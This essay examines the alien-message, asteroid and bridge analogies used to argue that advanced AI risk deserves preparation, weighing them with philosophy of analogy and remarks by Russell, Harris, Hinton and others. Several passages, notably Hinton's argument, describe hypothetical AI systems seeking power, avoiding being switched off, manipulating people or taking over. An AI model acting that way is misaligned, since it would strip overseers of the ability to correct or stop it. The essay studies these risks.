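# Analogies for taking AI risk seriously: the alien message, the asteroid and the bridge

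## What are the three analogies, and how can an analogy support a conclusion?

Some researchers, company heads and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. No catastrophe of this kind has happened before, so people who hold this view often argue by analogy. They describe a situation in which the listener would clearly take a danger seriously, then claim that the development of AI is like it. Three common analogies are a message from aliens, an asteroid and the building of bridges.

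Two technical terms come up in all three analogies. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly human-level abilities. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The central fear is that someone will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

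In the alien analogy, a far superior civilisation sends humanity a message saying that it will arrive in a few decades. Governments would surely start preparing at once, and an official who proposed waiting because the date is too far off would sound mad. People who use the analogy ask why "it is too far off" should sound any more reasonable as a reply to warnings about superintelligence.

In the asteroid analogy, astronomers find a large object on course for Earth. No living person has seen an impact on that scale, and most people know the idea from films, yet few would dismiss the astronomers' warning as science fiction. People who use the analogy want warnings about AI to get the same hearing, since audiences first saw that danger in films too.

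The bridge analogy compares AI developers to civil engineers and doesn't involve a disaster. Civil engineers aren't divided into those who build bridges and those who make sure bridges stay up, because "building bridges" already means building ones that stand. Anyone who tells AI developers this is arguing against the attitude that safety is someone else's job and belongs to a separate team or to critics outside the company.

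### From source case to target case

The familiar or imagined situation (aliens, asteroid, bridge) is the *source case*, and the development of advanced AI is the *target case*. The philosopher Paul Bartha gives the basic form of the argument in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013): the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty. A *disanalogy* is a difference between the two cases that bears on the conclusion.

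Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 to write such arguments in two columns. For the asteroid, a simple version looks like this:

| | Asteroid on course for Earth | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed likeness | Could kill a great many people | Could kill a great many people, if the warnings are right |
| Claimed likeness | Deflecting it takes years of preparation | Solving alignment takes years of research |
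| Difference | Nobody makes it | Companies build it |
| Difference | Follows an orbit that astronomers can calculate | Has no orbit to calculate |
| Feature to carry over | Preparation should start on discovery | Preparation should start now |

Hesse's "horizontal" relations run across a row and are the similarities and differences between the cases. Her "vertical" relations run down a column and connect features within one case, such as the years it takes to deflect an asteroid and the need to start early.

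Counting likenesses and differences is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. There is no settled way to count properties, and, as Bartha points out, whoever presents an analogy is partisan, since advocates list likenesses and critics list differences. John Stuart Mill came close to such counting in the nineteenth century, when he held that agreement in nine properties out of ten gives a probability of 0.9 that the next will agree too. An analogy can also hold between things that look nothing alike, such as an asteroid and a computer program. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are similar.

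Shared relations are still not enough to support a conclusion. Bartha borrows a joke example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as", said of swans, shares its logical properties with "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

What the swans lack is a link between the shared features and the conclusion. Hesse required a causal link in the source case, and she required that nothing essential to it be known to fail in the target. Physicists once developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with the flow of a fluid. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable on Hesse's account, because conservation is so central to the theory of fluids. (She also demanded observable likenesses between the two cases, a condition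 that would rule out every analogy in mathematics.)

Bartha thinks her conditions are on the right track but too strict, because they would rule out arguments like Benjamin Franklin's. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and from these he guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and this further one. Bartha also objects that whether a feature is essential depends on what the arguer wants to conclude. His own account has two conditions. The source case must have a clear connection between the shared features and the further one, and we must have reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The second condition requires that the two cases have no *critical* disanalogy. To find out whether a disanalogy is critical, we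 spell out the connection in the source case, note which features it relies on, and check whether the target is known to lack any of them.

For the asteroid, the connection is roughly that deflection takes years and the asteroid keeps approaching in the meantime. This reasoning depends on the size of the harm and the lead time, not on the danger being made of stone or coming from space, so the objection that "an AI is not a rock" is true but irrelevant. It is much less clear whether the reasoning depends on a known date of impact, so an objection about dates deserves a proper answer.

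Even a good analogy may establish little. When people call a conclusion plausible, Bartha says, they may mean that it has some degree of probability, or only that it deserves to be taken seriously and investigated. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that since the other planets circle the sun as Earth does, it is "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. The logician Susan Stebbing found this argument suggestive because Reid claimed so little, but Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. There is a similar dispute about AI analogies, most of which the writer Matthew Barnett rejects. Kenny Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people typically turn to analogy in fields they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Superintelligence is such a field, which explains both why analogies about it are so common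 and why nobody should rely on them heavily.

### Illustration, consistency and prediction

So far, every analogy has been treated as an argument that two things are alike in some further way. In his 2001 paper *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, the philosopher Bruce Waller objects to treating all analogies this way and distinguishes three uses.

Some analogies only illustrate a point. Experienced doctors tell interns about trainees who hear hoofbeats in the dark and conclude that they must come from a zebra. The story helps interns remember a known mistake, diagnosing a rare disease when a common one is more likely, but it doesn't prove anything about diagnosis.

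Other analogies support predictions. If two friends share tastes in films, food and poems, one will probably like a novelist the other loves. If she hates the novelist instead, the prediction was wrong, but neither friend has contradicted herself.

A *consistency argument* holds that whoever would act in the source case should also act in the target case, unless someone shows a relevant difference. Waller asks how someone who thinks it would be wrong for smarter and stronger aliens to slaughter us as delicacies can defend eating animals. He allows two replies. You can reject the principle behind your first judgment and accept that the aliens would do nothing wrong, or you can argue that the principle does not cover eating animals.

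A difference between two cases can undermine a prediction based on their similarity without undermining an argument that someone should, for consistency, act the same way in both. Suppose a tenant fitted a smoke alarm in a flat with an old gas cooker and now moves to a flat with an electric one. The change of cooker undermines a prediction that the new kitchen will catch fire as often as the old one did. But it doesn't answer a friend who says she should fit an alarm in the new flat too, since she fitted the first because a fire at night could kill her before she woke. That reason still applies, because the new flat can also burn while she is asleep. She would have an answer if the landlord had already installed alarms, or if she decided that she had been overcautious the first time.

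The example also shows that a consistency argument reduces the evidence a speaker must bring but does not eliminate the need for it. The friend does not have to put a number on the risk of fire in the new flat, but the risk has to be large enough for the tenant's own reason to apply. In an empty concrete shell, it would not be. Similarly, someone who thinks superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century can prepare for the aliens and ignore AI without inconsistency.

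Whether the source case has to be real also depends on how the analogy is used. Trudy Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, explains that a predictive analogy depends on the facts of its source. If campaigners infer from the abolition of slavery that citizens can abolish war, their inference works only if slavery did end, and largely through citizens' efforts. An argument from consistency can use an imaginary source. Nobody has received a message from aliens, so the alien story can't serve as evidence of what a superintelligence would do, but it may still show that a listener's views are inconsistent. Asteroids and bridges exist and have track records, so people can use them in either way and easily switch between the two without noticing.

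Govier and Waller disagree about whether a consistency argument is deductive. Waller thinks it is, because a general principle underlies the two cases and anyone who accepts the principle must accept the conclusion. Govier replies in *Should a priori analogies be regarded as deductive arguments?* that Waller confuses the argument a person actually gave with a philosopher's reconstruction of it. People often feel sure about two cases but cannot state a rule that covers both, and on Govier's account they can still make the argument. Waller's account is more useful when two people disagree about whether a difference between the cases matters, because someone then has to state the principle.

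Courts regularly have to decide whether a new case is enough like an earlier one for the same rule to apply. In 1932 the House of Lords held a maker of ginger beer liable for a snail in the bottle, because the drinker had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the duty of care to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. The duty did not extend to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

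### What research on AI analogies has found

In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI. He argues that such comparisons influence policy at five stages: what engineers invent, what scholars study, which problems reach the agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislators and courts respond. Much of his evidence comes from older technologies and other fields, and the effects can be small. In a 2011 experiment he cites, participants who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures more than those who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of both groups supported such measures.

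Maas's list includes "alien", which he notes draws attention to inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. It has no entries for the asteroid or the bridge. Maas wants people to ask which features a comparison emphasizes, which it hides, and what other comparison they could have chosen, and he does not try to pick the correct metaphor.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) gives a less familiar defense of analogies, based on a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She finds that researchers use the comparison in ways that don't require a close match, though she grants most of the differences that critics often cite when they call the two fields too different to compare. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, take encouragement from how bold the early plans for international control of atomic energy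 were, and learn what won't work. Many have proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and Hatz thinks that working out why the agency's methods would fail for AI is itself instructive.

That is a good defence of using analogies for research, but a weaker defence of using them to persuade. A listener who discovers why AI is unlike an alien fleet learns something about AI, but she also loses the reason she was given for preparing.

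### Agency, timing and controllability

Reasons for preparing against a danger nearly always involve who causes it, when it will come and what anyone can do about it. Critical disanalogies are therefore most likely to concern these three points, and we can test all three analogies on them.

*Agency* covers two questions. The first is whether the danger pursues goals and reacts to people. If it does, a defence that works once may fail the next time because the danger adapts, which an asteroid does not do. The second is whether people bring the danger about. If they do, they can choose not to create it, and somebody is responsible for that choice. Maas's list shows that people who call AI a tool raise questions about reliability and engineering, while those who call it an agent raise questions about its goals and incentives. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026),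 whose title is itself an analogy, describes an "analogy trap" in which regulators classify AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, although some systems already act as centres of power. It does not claim that these systems are conscious. Its criticism is relevant to the bridge analogy because a bridge is an engineered product.

*Timing* means how long remains until the danger arrives, how well anyone knows the date, and how long preparation takes. If a danger is thirty years away and preparation takes twenty-five, people can wait five years. If the danger might come in twenty, they are already late. So an uncertain date can be a reason to start sooner, if early work helps. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord uses a nuclear example to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive. Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite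 its security. Ord expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate, which would keep rivals close behind the leader and leave it very little time for safety research at the end.

*Controllability* is the question of whether people can prevent, steer or limit the danger, and by what means. If they have no means, they can only prepare by sheltering from the damage. If they have some, the means determine who must act. A space agency can push an asteroid aside without asking anyone to give up a product, whereas limits on AI restrict the companies and states that want to build it. Inspectors can track uranium because it is a physical material. Software is diffuse and changes quickly, so several researchers in Hatz's review would instead control the advanced chips that AI runs on. However, chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium. Once a developer releases a trained model's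 weights (the numbers that make it work), others can also run the model without repeating the training that the chip controls were supposed to prevent.

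## What is the message from aliens meant to show?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried out the alien analogy in a talk in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London. He kept the talk nontechnical because most of the audience were retired people without a scientific background. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on AI risk, that he offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: we all die, perhaps in an asteroid impact or a pandemic; we all live forever; we invent faster-than-light travel; a superior alien civilisation visits us; or we invent superintelligent AI. He picked superintelligent AI because it could help us avoid the catastrophes and achieve the rest, if the rest is possible.

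Russell told his audience that the arrival of superintelligence would in many ways be like the arrival of aliens, but much more likely. He then asked them to imagine that an alien civilisation had told us it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" wouldn't begin to describe the response, yet people had barely responded to the prospect of superintelligence. His complaint was that people were neglecting that prospect, and nothing in this first version of the analogy makes the aliens hostile.

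The analogy reached a much larger audience in the spring of 2014, when the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote an article with Russell. It was prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about a man who becomes a superhuman machine intelligence. The Huffington Post published the article in April, and the Independent ran almost the same text in May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They warned readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had told us it would arrive in a few decades. They thought we would hardly reply "call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but that the world was treating AI in more or less this way. They saw little serious research on the problem outside non-profit institutes. They also called AI potentially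 the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so their aliens, like Russell's, might turn out to benefit us.

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris used the analogy more narrowly, to answer AI researchers who reassure the public by saying that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris (2016) credits the analogy to Russell and changes the message to "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." One of the researchers had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris called the reassurance about time a non sequitur, because nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building such a machine safely. He also showed his audience 50 years drawn out in months to illustrate that it isn't very long.

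Russell turned the message into an e-mail in a later talk, then used that version in *Human Compatible*. The aliens write to humanity's address at the United Nations to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. They get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Russell's own forecast was longer. *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson's review of the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Russell's timeline as "say eighty years", which Russell described as considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's.

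Russell ended the Dulwich passage by saying that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. He and Hawking used nearly the same words in their article, and Russell (2021), *The Biggest Event in Human History*, the first of his four BBC Reith Lectures, took its title from them. According to The Herald, he told listeners in that lecture that general-purpose AI was still a long way off, then told them a story about Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. In September 1933 someone asked Rutherford whether humanity would unlock the energy of the atom within thirty years, and he dismissed the idea. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. In the e-mail story humanity wastes decades of notice, whereas Rutherford's contemporaries had no notice, only an expert's assurance that it wouldn't happen.

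By 2023 Russell thought the reply to the aliens needed updating. That March, he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he found governments much more willing to listen afterwards. "At the end of March," he told TIME, "humanity returned to the office." He also thought it had become more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

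### Visitors, invaders and an invitation

Other people have imagined different kinds of aliens. The economist Tyler Cowen asked readers what they would, and should, do differently if they expected "non-hostile but highly disruptive" aliens within the next ten years. The question doesn't mention AI. The Common Reader's *A simple question about space aliens*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, quotes it and tries to answer it. Its author would learn skills suited to a faster world, read about long time horizons, buy more gold and perhaps move to New Zealand.

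The historian Yuval Noah Harari also allowed that the aliens might be friendly. In his version, which Fortune (2023) reported from a technology festival, an alien species will arrive in five years. It may be nice and may cure cancer, but it will take away our power to control the world. Harari said people would be terrified.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, uses a version in which the aliens are clearly hostile. In a 2025 interview, summarised in Keen On's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, he argued that we should be as concerned as if we had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. He has put the fleet about ten years away. Hinton also describes existing AI systems as alien beings that understand and plan, and that may learn to manipulate us. His lecture "Are We Creating Alien Beings?",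 given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 26 May 2026, covered the risk of an AI takeover and how people might live alongside a superintelligence, according to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026). In the abstract of another talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton says he will speculate on why the public isn't more scared. He identifies two beliefs he considers mistaken: that language models only recombine words without understanding them, and that an AI cannot have experiences or real desires.

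He doesn't always use the alien analogy. Even in the session recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he compared us to the owner of a cute tiger cub who should worry about what happens when it grows up. Unlike an alien fleet seen through a telescope, the cub is already in the house, and somebody decided to keep it.

In the most recent version, people invite the aliens. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his complaint that the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. Days later he said on television that people had compared superintelligence to summoning an alien species. The Hindi newspaper Jagran quoted the remark in translation in *हम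 किसी एलियन को बुलावा दे रहे* (roughly "We are inviting an alien", 2026), so his original wording may have been a little different. He added that an alien mind we don't fully understand is frightening enough without any particular story about how the world ends.

| Version | How people find out | Who is coming | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors, 2014 | A message | A superior civilisation, intentions unstated | In a few decades |
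| Harris, 2016 | A message ending "Get ready" | A civilisation with a mothership | In 50 years |
| Russell, 2019 | An e-mail | A superior civilisation, intentions unstated | In 30 to 50 years |
| Cowen, during the pandemic | Not stated | Non-hostile but highly disruptive aliens | Within ten years |
| Harari, 2023 | Someone tells them | A species that may be nice but will take control | In five years |
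| Hinton, 2025 | A telescope | An invasion fleet | In about ten years |
| Coxon, 2026 | They do the summoning | A mind we don't fully understand | No date |

These changes affect how much the speaker has to prove. Almost anyone would prepare for an invasion fleet, but a speaker who uses that version must show that a superintelligence would be about as dangerous as an invader, which sceptics doubt. Cowen's version requires much less proof, since many people who think talk of extinction is silly still expect AI to be highly disruptive. It also justifies less action. Buying gold and moving to New Zealand may help one household cope with disruption, but they wouldn't keep humans in control of the planet. Harari's version falls in between. It doesn't assume malice, but it does assume that AI will take power from us, and a listener can reject that while accepting the rest.

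The number of years matters for a similar reason. Harris needed a distant date because he was arguing with people who thought a distant danger could wait. His point was that we wouldn't wait even if the aliens were fifty years away. Someone who says ten years, as Hinton does, no longer has to answer the objection that the danger is too far off, but has to justify that number.

It also matters whether the aliens send a message or an astronomer spots their fleet. Aliens who send a message have told us that they exist and when they will arrive, and we could write back to ask what they want. Without a message, someone has to detect the fleet, estimate when it will get here and persuade everyone else that the objects in the image are ships. Warnings about AI are more like the second case, since they come from human researchers whose colleagues often disagree with them.

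### The argument step by step

None of the people who use the analogy sets it out formally, but the versions have enough in common for us to reconstruct one argument:

1. Something more capable than humans is coming, or may well be.
2. Nobody knows what it will want, or whether it will be good for us.
3. We have notice, and enough time to do something useful.
4. If a superior alien civilisation gave us notice like this, we would prepare, and we would be right to.
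5. No difference between AI and the aliens removes our reason to prepare.
6. So we should be preparing for superintelligence now.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about AI, and an imaginary message can't be evidence for them. Step 4 is about what listeners would do and whether they would stand by it. Step 5 connects the two cases, and most objections to the analogy are objections to this step.

People who use the analogy argue for the claims about AI separately. To support the claim that something is coming, Hawking and his co-authors observe that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They add that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, as the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965. Harris asks doubters to find the mistake in one of three assumptions. These are that intelligence is information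 processing in a physical system, that we will keep improving our machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. If all three are true, he says, the speed of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually get us to superintelligence. These arguments give good reason to think superintelligence is possible and fair reason to expect it eventually. They don't give a date, though, while every message in the table except Coxon's summons does.

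Harris says a superintelligence needn't hate us to harm us. We don't hate ants, and we sometimes step over them on the pavement, but when we want to put up a building where they live, we destroy them without hesitation. He fears machines so competent that even a slight divergence between their goals and ours could be fatal. Hinton goes further, arguing in the tiger-cub session that an AI agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America first has to get to an airport. Gaining power and avoiding being switched off would help with almost any goal, so he expects capable agents to pursue both, whatever else they are for. If he is right, step 2 understates the case, because we would know something about what the newcomer wants without knowing its final aims. Hinton doesn't claim to know how it will turn out. He put the risk of a catastrophe within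 twenty years at about 20%, and called such numbers "gut feelings".

Step 4 mixes a prediction about how people would react to the message with a judgement about how they should, although it looks like the safest part of the argument. The argument needs only the judgement. Russell predicts pandemonium, which is different from preparation. Governments might well panic, deny the whole thing or argue over who gets to speak for Earth, and we could still say that they ought to have prepared.

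A listener can reject the judgement too. Some readers of the 2014 article took the story literally and discussed what humanity could do in a few decades against a vastly older civilisation. One suggested threatening to use up much of the solar system's energy, so that the aliens would gain by leaving us a share. Another pointed out that a Neanderthal is far cleverer than a fruit fly but about as helpless against a hydrogen bomb. If nothing we do would make a difference, it may be more sensible to enjoy the time that remains. So step 4 depends on the unstated assumption that preparation might work.

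The early versions also accuse us of not preparing, which isn't one of the six steps. The lines about leaving the lights on and the out-of-office reply were meant to show this. Unlike the rest of the argument, this accusation can go out of date, and by 2023 Russell thought it partly had. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports a different accusation from Coxon. On the day he resigned, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people are more frightened in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Unlike the absent recipients in Russell's e-mail, the staff on Coxon's account have read the warning and believe it, but they keep building AI because a competitor is building it too.

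### The starship and the comfort of not knowing

The second step can be used to dismiss the warnings as guesswork, because if nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, then nobody knows that it would do harm. In 2023 Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee where a change as large as AI will lead, and that people should give little weight to confident predictions of doom.

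Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in his title is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would know nothing about who was on board or why they were coming, but nobody would conclude from this that the ship was harmless.

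Russell uses the aliens to ask why we aren't preparing for AI, while Alexander uses them to test one reason for staying calm, which is that we can't predict what will happen. If that were a good reason to relax about AI, it would also be a good reason to relax about an alien starship, where everyone can see that it fails. This use of the analogy is more modest and safer, because Alexander doesn't have to show that AI resembles a starship in its motives or its date of arrival. He only needs both to be very uncertain, since the reason he is attacking depends only on uncertainty.

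The reply doesn't show that AI is dangerous, and going from "we have no idea" to "we will probably die" would be the same mistake in the other direction. It also doesn't answer Cowen's point that holding back has dangers of its own, including the danger that China would go ahead regardless. The analogy has no equivalent of these dangers, because the starship is coming whatever we do. A defender of Cowen could also say that we fear the ship because we already know something about it. It is enormous, it crossed interstellar space, and it is heading for us, so its owners could presumably do us great harm. That is a reasonable answer, but it gives up the appeal to total uncertainty. The two sides would then have to argue about what is known of AI's abilities, which is the argument Alexander wanted to have.

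### "Something over which we have some say"

The most obvious difference between AI and the aliens is that we are making the AI. Russell said so in the same talk, before he mentioned the thirty to fifty years' notice. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that "AI, unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say," and calls this perhaps the most important point.

The concession helps him with the weakest part of step 4. Preparing for vastly superior aliens might be useless, because their abilities and intentions were settled long before they wrote to us. But the people who build an AI system can still partly determine its abilities and goals. Anyone who would prepare for the aliens therefore seems to have even more reason to prepare for AI, which she and others can influence.

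But it also changes what counts as preparing. People can't stop the aliens from coming, but they could decide not to build a superintelligence, to build it later, or to build something less capable. The policy argument is mostly about which of these to choose. Someone who fully accepts the alien analogy has agreed that something must be done, but not yet to any of these options.

People who use the analogy disagree about how much say we have. Harris told his TED audience that "the train is already out of the station, and there's no brake to pull." He thought only a civilisation-wrecking event, such as a nuclear war or a global pandemic, could permanently stop intelligent machines from improving. He therefore assumed the machine would be built, and wanted a Manhattan Project to work out how to build it safely and avoid an arms race. Hinton similarly told Keen On that the AI revolution was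 inevitable and would have come perhaps a week later without his own contribution. The alien message or fleet fits both men's views fairly well, because they think AI is coming whatever anyone does.

Coxon's analogy of summoning aliens fits Russell's view better, because someone has to summon them and can stop. But when several companies are summoning them at once, the aliens may come even if one company stops.

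## How far does advanced AI resemble an alien arrival?

Aliens would already have their own aims and habits when people first heard of them, whereas companies train AI systems largely on human writing and sell access to one version while they train the next. In *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, Kind (2025) calls the alien comparison flawed because people will have chances to shape AI that they would never get with an alien civilisation. Whether this difference is critical depends on how much people can influence AI in practice.

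### Goals that come from training

Developers shape an AI system through the text they give it and the answers they reward. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes both steps in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). A developer first gives a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, passages of text that are each missing the last word. The network assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a second program adjusts the numbers to make the correct word more likely. Later, the developer pays people to compare several answers to the same request and uses their choices to train the system further.

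Matthew Barnett expects people to influence AI deeply. In the future he described in 2024, AIs fill roles that suit people and share most of our concepts because they learned from our data. People inspect them and choose the ones they trust.

But a system can learn from human data without working as people do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says many people call AI an alien intelligence because it learns and reasons so differently from us, despite being trained on so much human language. She describes an experiment by her group in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of her NeurIPS 2025 keynote. The researchers gave people and three AI models puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver studies a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it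 to a new grid. People saw the colours, while the models received numbers that stood for them. The researchers also asked for the rule in words.

When people got the new grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical orientation, OpenAI's o3 gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to lead to the right grid. Google's Gemini built its rule from numerical properties of the colour codes, which nobody looking at the colours could have noticed.

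Companies have released newer models since, and grid puzzles test concepts, not aims. The same gap could still occur with aims. A developer who rewards the answers she likes learns that the system gives them, but she has to find out separately why. Barnett's side can reply that 70% agreement is far more than anyone would expect from a creature that grew up around another star.

Hinton sees a different problem in the human origin of the data. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Hinton asked a New York audience in May 2026 whether they would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. He also said that human nature, including loyalty to the group and nastiness to outsiders, came from competition between warring bands of chimps. Aliens would have no particular reason to share those faults, but a system that learned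 from us might have picked them up along with our concepts, so being more like us wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

### Beings, fiction or tools

At the same event Hinton said that "we're making these beings", and that we should make sure they care about us. He said we'll have to accept that we aren't the only beings around, and compared this shock to learning from Copernicus that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe and from Darwin that we are animals.

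The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within days. He thinks AI researchers make "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. He argues in *New interview with Geoff Hinton* that two things can produce similar outputs by entirely different means, so a chatbot's words don't show that it has inner states like ours. He says a language model effectively memorises the internet, while a person builds a mental model by experiencing the world. Marcus adapted the reply from one he had written to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who he thinks made the same mistake.

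Marcus is right that fluent speech is poor evidence of consciousness, but the alien argument doesn't need AI to be conscious. Psychologists who study how people attribute minds to things often separate *agency*, which includes planning and self-control, from *experience*, which includes pain and pleasure. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a system can have some agency without any experience. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without feeling anything. Lichtenberg writes that if Hinton is wrong about new beings, "much of the urgency deflates", but that holds only for the question of what we would owe such beings. Someone can accept everything Marcus says about inner states and still fear what AI might do to us.

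His remark about memorising is a more serious objection to the alien argument, because a system that only repeats what it has read is hardly a superior newcomer. Mitchell partly agrees with him. In her Yale Review essay, she calls language models passive predictors without bodies or desires. Yet in 2026 an AI solved an old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining two areas of mathematics in a way that hadn't really been tried before. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she considers this kind of work creative, although nobody can say how the model found the solution or how many failed approaches it tried first.

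The alien argument applies even to an AI with no desires of its own, because what the AI does to reach a goal may still differ from what the person who set the goal had in mind. An example is what Freire and colleagues call an *agentic tool*, something between a hammer and a being. It is an artificial system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, while people still set its objectives and limits.

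The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather drop the alien analogy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they complain that both optimists and pessimists treat AI much like a separate species. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, and they don't expect its effects to be small. They regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

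Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on the difference between capability and power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI can be another such tool. On this view, a brilliant system has no power over a hospital or an electricity grid until somebody connects it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to demand reliable work on minor tasks before trusting a system with major ones.

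The most damaging difference between the two cases may be that an alien fleet would bring its own ships, energy and weapons, while an AI system runs on computers that people own and pay to maintain. The fleet story doesn't explain how an AI system would gain real influence, so a defender of the alien argument has to show how people would give it access or how it would find a way to take some.

But calling AI a technology doesn't settle whether people control it. Mitchell reports that some scholars group language models with writing, the printing press, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use what others have learned and work together on a large scale. Markets and bureaucracies have no minds, but they are very hard to stop and regularly produce results that nobody inside them wants.

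If lawmakers see AI as a tool, Mitchell writes, they might regulate its uses as they regulate medical devices or car designs. If they see it as an agent that may go rogue, they will want stricter rules, such as limits on the computing power companies may use for training.

### An arrival in instalments

An alien fleet would arrive once, but AI companies release improved models every few months, and anyone can question the latest one. A closer analogy would be a series of ships, starting small, each with a smarter crew than the last that agreed to be tested. People could learn a good deal about these visitors before the largest ship landed.

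How much people learned about an alien would depend on their tests. Mitchell tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Many scientists believed he could, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran controlled experiments. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been reading faces. AI researchers have made similar mistakes. One system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well, but it also did well without the diagrams, because something in the wording gave the answers away.

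Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals, but those methods are slow. In 2007, a group reported that infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a different puppet push it down, then nearly always reached for the helper. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes, and found that babies chose whichever puppet appeared in the scenes with bouncing. The first team's lead author disputed this in 2015. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no preference for the helper. Researchers took seventeen years to get that far with one question about babies, and in that time an AI company would have replaced its model dozens of times.

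A test can also make a system look weaker than it is. When Mitchell's group showed the grid puzzles to the models as images, the models did badly, but in some cases they stated the right rule and failed only because they misjudged the size of the grid. Someone who looked only at the scores would have missed this ability. For anyone who relies on early models for a warning, underestimating a system is more dangerous than overestimating it.

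Unlike the landing of a starship, the arrival of AI has no date that everyone agrees on. Mitchell (2024), in *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote soon after the release of ChatGPT that a threshold had been reached, "as if a space alien suddenly appeared". Others saw ChatGPT as a clever form of autocomplete.

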